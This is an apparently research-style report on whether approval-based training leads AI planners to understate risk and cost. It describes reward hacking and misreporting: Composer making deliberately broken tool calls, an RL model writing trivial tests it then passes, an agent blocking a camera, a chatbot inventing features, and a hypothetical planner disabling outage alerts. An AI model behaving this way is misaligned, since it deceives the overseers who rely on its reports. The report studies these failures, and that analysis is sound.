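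A reward can also favour overconfidence without any reviewer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses rewards that depend on whether an answer is correct and, in some cases, on the model's stated confidence. If only correctness counts, the reward gives no incentive to raise or lower the stated confidence. In another scheme, the model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right, but overstating that chance loses less reward than understating it. In one version of that scheme, when the true chance is 50%, stating 70% loses about 0.017 of the reward, while stating 30% loses about 0.026. A model whose stated figures vary from one attempt to the next would therefore do slightly better by aiming above the true chance.

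### How agents estimate success, cost and time

Researchers need to know how models estimate when no approval is at stake before they can attribute a trained planner's low estimate to its training. Several recent studies provide that baseline.

Models usually overestimate their chances of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated its chances on a set of 1,140 short programming tasks, although most could tell better than chance which tasks they would solve. *Blind Spots* (2026) covers longer tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and found gaps of 13 to 41 percentage points between predicted and actual success. Smaller models did worse. The models lowered their predictions on the harder of two sets of tasks, but their success rate fell by more.

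Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three agents to judge finished fixes for 100 software problems. On average, the agents gave the fixes a 73%, 77% and 61% chance of being correct. The fixes were correct 35%, 22% and 27% of the time.

Seeing the finished work sometimes made the estimates less accurate. In one case, an agent that had read only the problem put the chance of success at 45% and correctly identified the main risk. After reading a plausible fix, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the fix failed. The average estimates were all too high, whether the models were rating their own fixes or another model's, so favoring their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. One model rated its own fixes 23 points higher than another model's, but a second model rated another model's fixes above its own.

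The wording of the request also affected the estimates. When Kaddour and colleagues told the agents to look for bugs before estimating, the share of failed fixes that the agents gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. For one of the three models, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad fixes by almost the same amount, so the model became more cautious but no better at telling them apart. A comparison of estimates before and after approval training would therefore have to use identical instructions.

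AI models tend to underestimate their computing costs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models predict how many tokens they would use on 500 software tasks, after giving them a worked example and the chance to inspect the code. All eight usually guessed too low, and the correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39. In *BAGEN* (2026), agents estimated partway through a task how much more of their budget it would take. They guessed too low more often than too high in all twenty combinations of model and task setting, and the weaker models were more optimistic.

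Models' estimates of time, by contrast, are mostly too long. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models to estimate how long they would take on each of 68 tasks. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too long and GPT-4o's was between three and four times too long, while those of two small open models were somewhat too short. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested newer agents on 222 tasks, some of which took hours. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were too long, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest error, with forecasts about three times too long on average.

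GPT-5 therefore underestimated its tokens in one study and overestimated its time in another. The tasks were different, but a general tendency to understate the time and tokens a task needs would not produce this pattern. Lack of information is a better explanation. Garikaparthi notes that models are trained on a great deal of text about how long people take over tasks but can't observe their own speed. They also have little information about how quickly tokens add up when an agent rereads its earlier work at every step.

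This baseline makes approval training harder to study, because lowering an estimate can make it more accurate. If a planner estimates 15 minutes for a job that takes 6, and approval training lowers the estimate to 8, the planner has become more accurate by accident. The same pressure would make a token estimate that is already too low even less accurate. Researchers would have to measure the true cost as well as the change in the estimate, and should expect different results for different kinds of cost.

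### Coding tools trained on acceptance

Cursor has described two systems that it trained on what users accepted. The first, in Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

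0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming the same number of requests, the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). So the main gain was fewer unwanted interruptions, and the higher acceptance rate alone doesn't show that the suggestions got better.

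Such a reward would discourage a planner from proposing a hopeless plan, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to understate. If an honest description has a 20% chance of approval, the planner earns more by proposing nothing. But if understating the risk would raise that chance to 60%, the planner would earn 0.35 on average, which is more than it earns by proposing nothing.

The developers report no side effects for the Tab model, but they do for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and that it also learned to make broken tool calls deliberately. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and the developers originally discarded any example with an incorrect call. Making a broken call when it was likely to fail a task therefore let Composer avoid a negative reward. The developers fixed this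 by counting broken calls as failures.

In both cases, Composer learned to avoid being judged. A planner might do the same if its developers removed from the training data any plan that lacked a usable cost estimate. It could then leave the estimate vague whenever an honest figure would lead to rejection.

The training also seems to have made Composer more useful. In a live comparison, its edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are less forgiving than simulated tests, so each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. This is plausible for code that users can test within an hour.

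### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures a planner's stated risk or cost before and after training on approval, and no published test that does so has been found. Goel and colleagues had the same model before and after training but didn't ask it for estimates. Bai and colleagues had estimates and true costs but didn't train the models.

A developer could combine the two methods by having a coding agent attach a token estimate to each plan, training the agent on engineers' approvals, and carrying out a random sample of plans from before and after training, including rejected ones. Token counts would be convenient to start with because software records them automatically. The developer would need to run each plan several times, since Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same task typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. Measuring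 risk would take far more runs. If a plan has a 10% chance of causing an outage, there is about a one-in-eight chance that twenty runs would produce no outage.

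## How far the reviewer can check or discount the planner's claims

A manager may be able to correct for a planner's bias without measuring it. If the planner put the risk of an outage at 2% for each of ten migrations and three of them caused outages, the manager will stop believing the 2% figure. One could therefore object that approval-based training will not encourage understatement, because reviewers will learn to discount optimistic plans and low figures will no longer win approval.

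Discounting works well when the bias is regular. Suppose the planner halves every estimate, so that it states a 10% risk as 5% and a 2% risk as 1%. The manager can double each figure to recover the original estimates. But if the manager's verdicts still feed into training, descriptions that quarter the estimate will now receive more reward than those that halve it. The stated figures can keep falling until they are all close to zero. If the planner describes both a 10% risk and a 2% risk as "well under 1%", the manager cannot distinguish them by applying a correction.

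### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call communication cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending a message and the receiver can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows more than the receiver and wants a somewhat different decision. Such a sender can convey only a rough version of what it knows. In effect, it divides the possible values into intervals and reports which one contains the true value.

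*Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a formula for one version of this model that can be applied to a migration budget. Suppose the job may need anything from 0 to 1,000 engineer-hours, with every figure equally likely. The manager wants a budget that matches the need, while the planner's reward is highest for a budget 100 hours above it. For each of them, the loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual budget and the one they prefer.

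If the manager took exact figures at face value, the planner would gain by adding 100 hours to each, so exact figures can't be credible. The planner can credibly report only whether the job needs more or less than 300 hours, and the manager then budgets 650 or 150 hours. A planner whose job needs exactly 300 hours would prefer a budget of 400, which is 250 away from either option, so it gains nothing by misreporting. If the planner wanted at least 250 hours more than the job needs, even this rough report would not be credible.

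A planner trained only on approval has less in common with the manager than that, because it earns 1 for any approved plan, whether sound or dangerous. Wolitzky notes that when the sender always wants a yes, the sender's messages are uninformative in every equilibrium (every stable combination of the two sides' behaviour). If "2% risk" won approval more often than "10% risk", the planner would write "2% risk" on every plan, and the phrase would no longer distinguish between plans.

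A rational manager would therefore ignore the stated risk and rely on what they already knew. If 30% of migration plans are sound, and the manager approves only plans that are at least 50% likely to be sound, the manager will reject every plan. The manager is not misled, but the company misses out on the sound migrations, which it should have carried out.

### Asking which plan is safest

The manager can sometimes learn more by choosing among several plans than by judging one. Wolitzky describes an example from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will buy at most one. Each good is worth between 0 and 1 to the buyer, and only the seller knows how much. The seller earns the same from either sale, so it gains nothing by lying about which good is better. The buyer can therefore believe the ranking, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

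A planner that receives a reward of 1 for any approved plan is like a seller who wants to make a sale but doesn't care which product the buyer chooses. Its claim that "the staged migration is safer than the overnight one" could therefore be informative even where its claim that "the risk is 2%" is not.

In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) consider a sender that also has a favourite outcome. In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, reform 2 or neither. Exactly one reform is good, and each is equally likely to be. The lawmaker will pass a reform if more than 75% sure that it is good, and at exactly 75% is indifferent between passing it and passing neither. The think tank gets a payoff of 1 if reform 1 passes and 2 if reform 2 passes.

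If the lawmaker always followed its advice, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. In Lipnowski and Ravid's equilibrium, it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good, and also a third of the time when it is bad. The recommendation therefore leaves the lawmaker exactly 75% sure that reform 2 is good, and the lawmaker passes it only half the time. Recommending reform 2 is then worth 1 on average to the think tank, the same as recommending reform 1, which the lawmaker always passes, so the think tank no longer gains by overselling reform 2. A manager who knows that a planner's training favours cheap plans could similarly be more suspicious when the planner praises the cheapest plan than when it praises an expensive one.

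*Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) cites a proof that no informative equilibrium in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's class of games survives slight uncertainty about what the sender wants. Training could easily leave a planner with a small, unnoticed preference for shorter plans, and its rankings might then reflect length rather than safety.

### Claims the reviewer can check

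Suspicion works better when the manager can verify what the planner writes. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who can leave facts out but can't state false ones. If the buyer can also tell when something is missing, the salesman discloses everything that matters.

Suppose every planner must rehearse its migration on a copy of the database, and the log shows a risk of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% or 10%, all equally likely. The planner can attach the log or leave it out. If no planner attached it, the manager would assume the average, 6%, and planners with 2% or 4% would gain by attaching theirs. The missing logs would then be those with 6%, 8% and 10%, so the manager would read a missing log as 8%, and planners with 6% would gain by attaching theirs. A missing log would then mean 9% on average, so planners with 8% would gain by attaching theirs too. Only a planner with 10%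 has nothing to gain, so the manager can treat a missing log as 10%.

The result holds only if the manager knows that a log exists. If some planners never ran a rehearsal, the manager can't tell whether a missing log means bad results or no rehearsal. The planner that didn't mention the untested backup benefited from this, because the manager had no reason to expect a statement about it. A form with a required line for the date of the last successful restoration would make the omission visible.

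Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts, all of them true, and the buyer correctly assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A manager who has time for only five of twenty facts about a plan should likewise expect the planner to report the five most favourable. Even a suspicious manager can't tell whether the other fifteen are slightly worse or disastrous.

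*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two extremes of a continuum, and the claims in a single plan can span most of it. The manager can look up a licence fee and spot-check a timing, but has almost no way to check a stated probability. The catch rate k and penalty L in the migration model will therefore vary between lines of the plan, and training should favour understatement in the lines where both are low.

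People are less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), 212 students played a disclosure game for 45 rounds. A computer drew a number from 1 to 5, and the sender could reveal it or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more for high ones. By the reasoning about missing logs, a receiver should guess 1 when the sender stays silent.

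Senders revealed nearly all the 4s and 5s, 89% of the 3s, 41% of the 2s and 6% of the 1s. The numbers they withheld averaged 1.58, but receivers guessed 2.02 on average. Receivers never learned the true number when a sender withheld it, and their guesses barely improved with practice. In a further experiment that gave players full feedback, behaviour moved towards full disclosure. In the published version of the study, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) also found that senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average.

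A manager reviewing migrations is more like the players who got no feedback, because a plan with a 10% risk usually goes smoothly. Jin and colleagues tested a remedy that might carry over. When they told some receivers how often senders had revealed each number, those receivers' guesses improved. Telling receivers only the average revealed number didn't help. A company could audit a sample of plans and tell its managers which kinds of facts the planners had left out.

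### A truthful test that favours approval

Even accurate and fully disclosed evidence can work in the planner's favour if the planner decides what to test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs the investigation but must report its result honestly, and the judge knows the design.

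The same numbers apply to the manager who thinks 30% of plans are sound. Suppose the planner chooses a rehearsal that every sound plan passes and that three in seven unsound plans also pass, perhaps because the rehearsal uses only a small part of the database. Out of 100 plans, all 30 sound ones pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsound ones. A plan that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being sound, which is just enough for approval, so the manager approves all 60, including the 30 unsound ones.

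The manager is never mistaken about the odds. The planner couldn't gain by choosing an even easier rehearsal, because a pass would then mean less than even odds and the manager would reject everything.

| Evidence the manager gets | Plans approved out of 100 | Unsound plans approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that nobody can check | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| A rehearsal that always gives the right answer | 30 | 0 | 100 |
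| The rehearsal that wins the most approvals | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The rehearsal the planner prefers leaves the manager no better off than having no evidence. The manager makes 70 correct decisions, rejecting 40 unsound plans and approving 30 sound ones, but rejecting every plan would also have been right 70 times.

A stricter manager would get better evidence. If approval required a 75% chance that the plan was sound, the planner's best rehearsal would pass 40 plans, only 10 of them unsound. But a manager who would be content with even odds may not hold out for 75% when offered a plan with a 60% chance of being sound. Developers can commit to a strict standard more easily, because they can write it into the training reward.

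The model also assumes that the planner can't hide a result once it is known. A real planner might run several rehearsals and report only the one that passed, so the reviewer would again have to detect what was left out.

### The price of discounting

The reviewers in these models understand the planner's incentives and adjust to them, but a fixed reward model doesn't. If it learned from past verdicts that a stated risk of 2% tends to win approval, it will give the same credit to 2% after the planner has begun to state 2% for every plan. Adding text to its input, as the critics did for the reward model that had no access to the story, helps only if that text reveals the true risk.

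Developers can retrain a reward model on new verdicts, but it will learn to discount the planner's claims only as much as the people giving those verdicts do. If those people never find out how the plans turned out, the new reward model may reward understated risks and costs as much as the old one did.

A trained planner may also differ from the economists' sender. The penalty for drift and the limited length of training could keep its estimates far from meaningless. A manager who ignored them altogether would then lose useful information.

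Partial discounting also penalizes honest planners, because the reviewer discounts their claims as much as dishonest ones. If the manager in the migration model doubles every stated risk before deciding, each percentage point of stated risk lowers the chance of approval by eight points instead of four. A planner that honestly states 10% then wins approval only 20% of the time, while one that states 5% for the same plan wins it 60% of the time if nobody catches the understatement.

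Without discounting, honesty was optimal when k(0.6 + L) ≥ 4. With doubling, the condition becomes:

k(0.2 + L) ≥ 8

At k = 5, the penalty needed to keep the planner honest rises from 0.2 to 1.4, which is more than the value of an approval. It rises because each point of understatement gains the planner twice as much, and the planner has less to lose if the manager catches a false figure. Adding a flat five points to every stated risk does less harm. An honest planner then wins approval 40% of the time, and the penalty needed is 0.4.

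A manager who sensibly discounts the planner's claims may approve fewer bad plans today but also strengthen the planner's incentive to understate risk and cost. The manager can limit this effect by not discounting figures that the planner backs with checkable evidence, such as a rehearsal log.

### How well people review

Checking and discounting a planner's claims both depend on the reviewer's attention, and a plan's layout may affect how well the reviewer uses that attention. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people read an AI model's solutions to problems in arithmetic, factual question-answering and logic. The solutions came in six formats, including plain step-by-step reasoning and Plan-and-Solve, which sets out a plan before carrying it out. The researchers planted a single error in some of the solutions.

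Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format. Overall, 26% of participants preferred it, against 22% for plain reasoning. But participants reported an error in 19.2% of correct Plan-and-Solve solutions, compared with 7.7% of correct plain-reasoning solutions. Such false alarms could lead a manager to reject an honest plan. A format that breaks a problem into smaller ones had the highest false-alarm rate, 20.8%, although more participants chose it than any other as the best for evaluating an answer critically.

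When a solution contained an error, participants identified the faulty step 57.1% of the time with Plan-and-Solve and 95.5% with plain reasoning. Some of the other answers may have pointed to a different step, so the remaining percentages don't measure how many errors people overlooked.

The two false-alarm rates differ by only about three judgements, because each participant judged one solution per format in this part of the study and about half of those solutions were correct. Lim and colleagues also tested solutions to problems rather than proposals for action. Their results still give some reason to doubt that people prefer the formats in which they judge most accurately, and an approval reward depends on what people prefer.

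Reviewers also pay less attention as requests repeat. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which a coding tool asks for permission so often that people stop looking closely at what they approve. This may partly explain why users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, though most of those requests are probably harmless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer.

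Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. They also judged commands rather than plans. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users read plans more closely than commands, though it doesn't show that they reject the right ones. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include many database migrations.

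An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can consistently miss the same kinds of problem. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with artificial attacks and shared the ones that got through. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On a separate set of attacks, the updated classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Developers could test a reward model in the same way, by searching for plans that understate risk or cost but still score highly, and correcting the model before the planner learns to produce them.

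### Rival planners and critics

Competition between planners might make up for some of the reviewer's weaknesses. In *Competitive Cheap Talk*, Li, Rantakari and Yang (2014) model agents who each know the value of their own project, and a decision maker who must adopt exactly one. Every agent benefits if the best project is chosen, but gets something extra if their own is chosen. Nobody can check their claims, yet each agent conveys more information as the number of agents grows. With more rivals, an agent who exaggerates is more likely to displace a project that would have served everyone better.

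This reasoning holds only if agents benefit from a rival's good project. A planner trained only on approval gets nothing when another planner's plan is chosen, so the result doesn't apply. If the manager picks the plan with the lowest stated risk, adding rivals probably makes matters worse, as it did when the manager chose the lowest of several noisy cost estimates.

Boleslavsky and Cotton (2015), in *Limited Capacity in Project Selection*, find that an organisation can benefit from being unable to fund every proposal, even when agents care only about winning. Each agent designs a test of its own proposal and can't distort or hide the result. If the organisation can fund every proposal, the tests are worth nothing to it, just as a rehearsal designed to win the most approvals is worth nothing to a reviewer. If it can fund only one, each agent has to beat the other, so the tests become more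 informative.

The effect is large with the manager's numbers. Suppose two planners each have a 30% chance of having a sound plan, and the manager can approve only one. A planner whose rehearsal puts its plan's chance of being sound at exactly 50% now loses to a rival with a slightly higher chance. In equilibrium, about 57% of the time, each planner's rehearsal reveals that its plan is unsound. Otherwise, it puts the chance that the plan is sound between 50% and 88%.

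Over 100 such pairs, the manager approves about 68 plans, of which about 48 are sound and 20 unsound. Without the limit, the manager would approve 120 plans, 60 of them unsound. The company therefore loses 12 sound plans because of the limit but avoids 40 unsound ones. If most plans were sound, the limit could easily do more harm than good, as Boleslavsky and Cotton also conclude.

The reviewer can also have two models report on the same plan. Wolitzky describes an equilibrium in which two informed senders both tell the truth because the receiver responds to any disagreement with an action that is bad for both. Rejecting the plan would work as that action, since neither planner is rewarded for a rejected plan. But two copies of one model, trained on the same verdicts, would probably learn to give the same low estimate of risk or cost, so the reviewer would see no disagreement.

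In a debate, the second model argues against the first. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two language models defended different answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no arguments. Judges were also more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single model defend an answer the researchers had assigned to it.

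Plan review has no complete text to quote from. A critic rewarded when the manager rejects a plan also has its own reason to exaggerate, so a manager who gets risk estimates of 2% from the planner and 30% from the critic learns little about the true risk. But the critic also has a reason to mention an untested backup, and the manager can check whether anyone has ever restored it.

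## Whether approval comes before or after the plan is carried out

A manager can ask about backups before anyone moves a record, and can also wait until the migration is over to give the verdict used in training. By then the company knows how many hours the work took and whether there was an outage, so an underestimate should be harder to get away with.

Approval given before a plan is carried out rewards the planner for how good the plan looks. Approval given afterward is a kind of outcome reward. It rewards the planner for how good the results look, which a capable system may also be able to influence. Researchers disagree about which is safer. Google DeepMind's MONA method deliberately excludes results from the approval, while Princeton's RLHS method deliberately includes them.

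### How MONA shortens the agent's horizon

Farquhar and colleagues published Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) in January 2025 as a way to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would reject if they understood it. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

Suppose the planner also carries out the migration, first preparing the new server and then switching over. During the preparation, it could turn off the alert that reports outages. This earns no reward at the time, but it makes the switchover more likely to score well.

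In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action at step i that leads to the highest expected value of:

r_i + γr_(i+1) + γ²r_(i+2) + …

Here r_i is the reward for the current step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose γ is 1 and the switchover earns a reward of 1 if no alert goes off and 0 if one does. With a true risk of 10%, the planner's expected reward is 0.9 if it leaves the alert on and 1 if it turns the alert off, so training favours turning it off.

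The one-step objective keeps only the first term:

r_i

Preparing the server earns 0 either way, so training no longer favours turning off the alert. But it no longer favours careful preparation either, because its benefits also come later.

MONA adds an approval term, A_i, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task:

r_i + A_i

The manager might give 0.5 for a well-prepared server with the alert on and 0.2 for the same server with it off, because turning it off seems pointless. Training then favours leaving it on, even if the manager hasn't worked out that the planner could use the alert to cheat.

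The overseer may consult forecasters or spend weeks on research before approving an action, but must not check what the action led to. An agent trained with MONA would therefore be unlikely to learn a move like one the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and nobody would have approved it in advance.

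### What the agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues' theorem uses a diagram with arrows showing what affects what. An agent has a control incentive over something if controlling it directly could bring the agent more of the reward it is being trained to get. In the diagram, this means a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that thing, to that reward.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward, whereas in MONA they run only through the current state, reward and approval. Farquhar and colleagues therefore conclude that training gives a MONA agent no incentive to set up high rewards or easy approvals for later steps.

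The timing of approval matters for plans that need approval in stages. A planner trained in the ordinary way could understate the cost of the first stage, get the company committed, and then win approval for the expensive stages once turning back was impractical. Promoters of public works have used similar tactics. MONA should remove the reward for getting the company committed, but the planner would still gain by making the first stage look cheap enough to approve.

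The theorem covers an agent's incentives and doesn't guarantee its behaviour. An agent might find a harmful strategy by chance, with each step looking sensible to the overseer, or it might have acquired long-term goals in some other way.

### Writing tests and then passing them

In the most relevant experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model graded whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The program's reward was mainly the share of Gemini's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

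MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards, but ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the test-writing step with the reward the program later earned.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model had learned to cheat. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order. It then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary models earned more training reward but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

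A planner that defines success for a migration it has planned is in a similar position. If it will later earn a reward for meeting that definition, it has a reason to propose an easy one, such as "the new system is running on Monday morning".

The researchers also used a small grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the published results. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did what the designers wanted 99.9% of the time.

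That MONA agent received approval computed from an ideal strategy. Heath replaced this with approval from a simple trained model, which is closer to a reward model fitted to a manager's verdicts. The best agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that seldom completes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

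### The incentive that MONA leaves in place

Writing a plan description and receiving a verdict on it happen in a single step. If the planner states a 2% risk for a plan with a 10% risk and the manager approves, the planner receives the reward immediately, so there is no later reward for MONA to cut off.

Farquhar and colleagues concede that the agent still has an incentive to impress the rater, and that this incentive can do more harm when the agent explains its action first, as a planner does. They write in their blog post that the agent still benefits if it can "make its plan seem as good as possible" when it is rated.

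RLHF on single replies already has the same kind of short horizon as MONA. That short horizon did not prevent approval training from making wrong answers more convincing in experiments, so MONA could have the same problem.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with better oversight and keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. In the migration, the manager could approve a rehearsal first, then the copying, then the switchover, and would probably estimate the cost of a rehearsal more accurately than the cost of the whole migration. Smaller steps help less with risk, because most of the danger of an outage may lie in the switchover, and a stated risk of 2% is no easier to check for that step than for the whole plan.

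In the comments on the blog post, someone asked whether this kind of training would just produce actions that look good to the judges. Someone defending the method replied that an agent with a careless overseer would probably be inefficient rather than useless, and recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action to help avoid simple errors. In a staged migration, the manager would then see the log before rating the rehearsal, but would still have to rate the switchover without knowing how the following weeks turned out.

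### Waiting for the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. People who rate advice as soon as they receive it have to predict how things will turn out, and the advice itself influences their prediction, so an AI system can raise its rating by making them too optimistic.

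In the main experiment, a chatbot helped a shopper choose among three products. The chatbot could see every feature and price, while the shopper had to ask. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the shopper, decided what to buy and compared the service with what it received in another conversation. It judged the conversations as soon as they ended when giving immediate feedback, but with hindsight it first learned whether the product met the shopper's requirement.

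Liang and colleagues measured how well the shopper had really done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. If the product had the feature, the score was the price of the cheapest product with that feature divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

After reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, a Llama 2 model received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the shoppers' average score was −0.71. At least 71% of shoppers must therefore have bought something unsuitable. With hindsight feedback, the average rating was 0.41, but the score rose to 0.18. When the researchers used the small chatbot model itself to simulate the outcomes, the score was 0.12, so even a fairly weak simulator gave most of the benefit.

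In one example, the shopper needed a television with 8K resolution and none of the three had it. The model trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the model trained with hindsight said that none did.

The researchers then tested two versions of a newer model with 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
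|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Shopper's score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, people were about equally happy with both chatbots until they saw the outcome. This is the most troubling result for a manager who reviews plans in advance.

Liang and colleagues call the pattern "positive illusion". The chatbot invents or exaggerates good features and omits or plays down bad ones. Omitting or playing down a television's flaws is like understating a plan's risks. Rating the chatbot in hindsight removes the reward for this, because the rater learns that the feature is missing, whatever the chatbot said.

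In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. Approval given after a plan is carried out has the same gap, because a rejected migration has no results. If a manager turns down a plan because of an honest estimate of 10%, there is no outcome to show that the planner deserved credit for the estimate. Simulated outcomes could fill this gap, since a simulator can also run rejected plans.

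### What a finished migration reveals

A television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, but the claims in a plan description vary in how clearly the results can contradict them:

| Understatement | What comes to light afterwards |
|---|---|
| 320 hours stated for a 400-hour job | The timesheets show the overrun almost every time |
| Licence fees left out | The invoice shows them, if it arrives before the rating |
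| 150 hours of finance work left out | The finance department notices, but the manager may not |
| A 10% risk of an outage stated as 2% | Nothing, nine times out of ten |
| An untested backup left out | Nothing, unless somebody needs the backup |

Waiting longer before rating helps with some of these. Liang and colleagues prove that the further ahead an evaluator sees, the closer their hindsight verdict gets to that of someone who has seen all the consequences. Suppose each week after the migration can matter by up to one point, and each counts 90% as much as the week before. At the switchover, the later weeks could still change the total by up to 9 points. After ten more weeks that falls to about 3, and after fifty more it is less than 0.05. A manager who waits a few months would see the invoice and probably hear from the finance department.

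Even if the manager waits until after the migration to give approval, a smooth result is weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose the manager initially thinks the risk of an outage is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. A smooth migration raises the probability that it was 2% only from 50% to 52%. An outage would raise the probability that it was 10% from 50% to 83%, but the manager seldom sees one.

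Even a large penalty for outages doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the planner earns 1 for a smooth migration, −1 for an outage and 0 for a rejected plan. Once approved, a plan with a 10% risk of an outage earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, whatever risk the planner stated. In the migration model, an honest description won approval 60% of the time, while one that stated zero risk always won approval if nobody caught the false claim. The honest planner therefore earns 0.48 on average and the dishonest one 0.80.

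Raising the penalty for an outage above 9 would make the plan worth less than nothing to the planner. The planner would then do best to get it rejected, for example by overstating the risk. This would keep the company from running a dangerous migration, which is an advantage of later approval. But the planner would still be choosing its stated risk to get the decision it wanted, so the figure wouldn't have to be accurate.

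The manager might also be angrier about an outage after a promise of zero risk. This extra penalty would apply only one time in ten, so it would have to exceed 3.2, more than three times the reward for a smooth migration, for an honest estimate to earn more on average than the promise. Adding it would also be a step towards scoring the estimate itself.

More generally, as Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prospective Hindsight*, training only on results reinforces a lucky success as much as one the agent had good reason to expect. They have the model predict whether its attempt will succeed before it sees the result, and by default they give double weight to attempts where the prediction was wrong. On science questions, this lowered the failure rate among predicted successes from 34.2% to 23.9% at the end of training. Giving extra weight at random lowered it only to 33.3%, although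 it did at least as much for average accuracy.

This should help when a planner is often confident and wrong, but much less when the risk is a rare outage. Zhang and colleagues have the model predict success or failure, or report uncertainty. If the planner predicts success for a migration with a 10% risk of failure, it will be right nine times out of ten, and those nine attempts get no extra weight.

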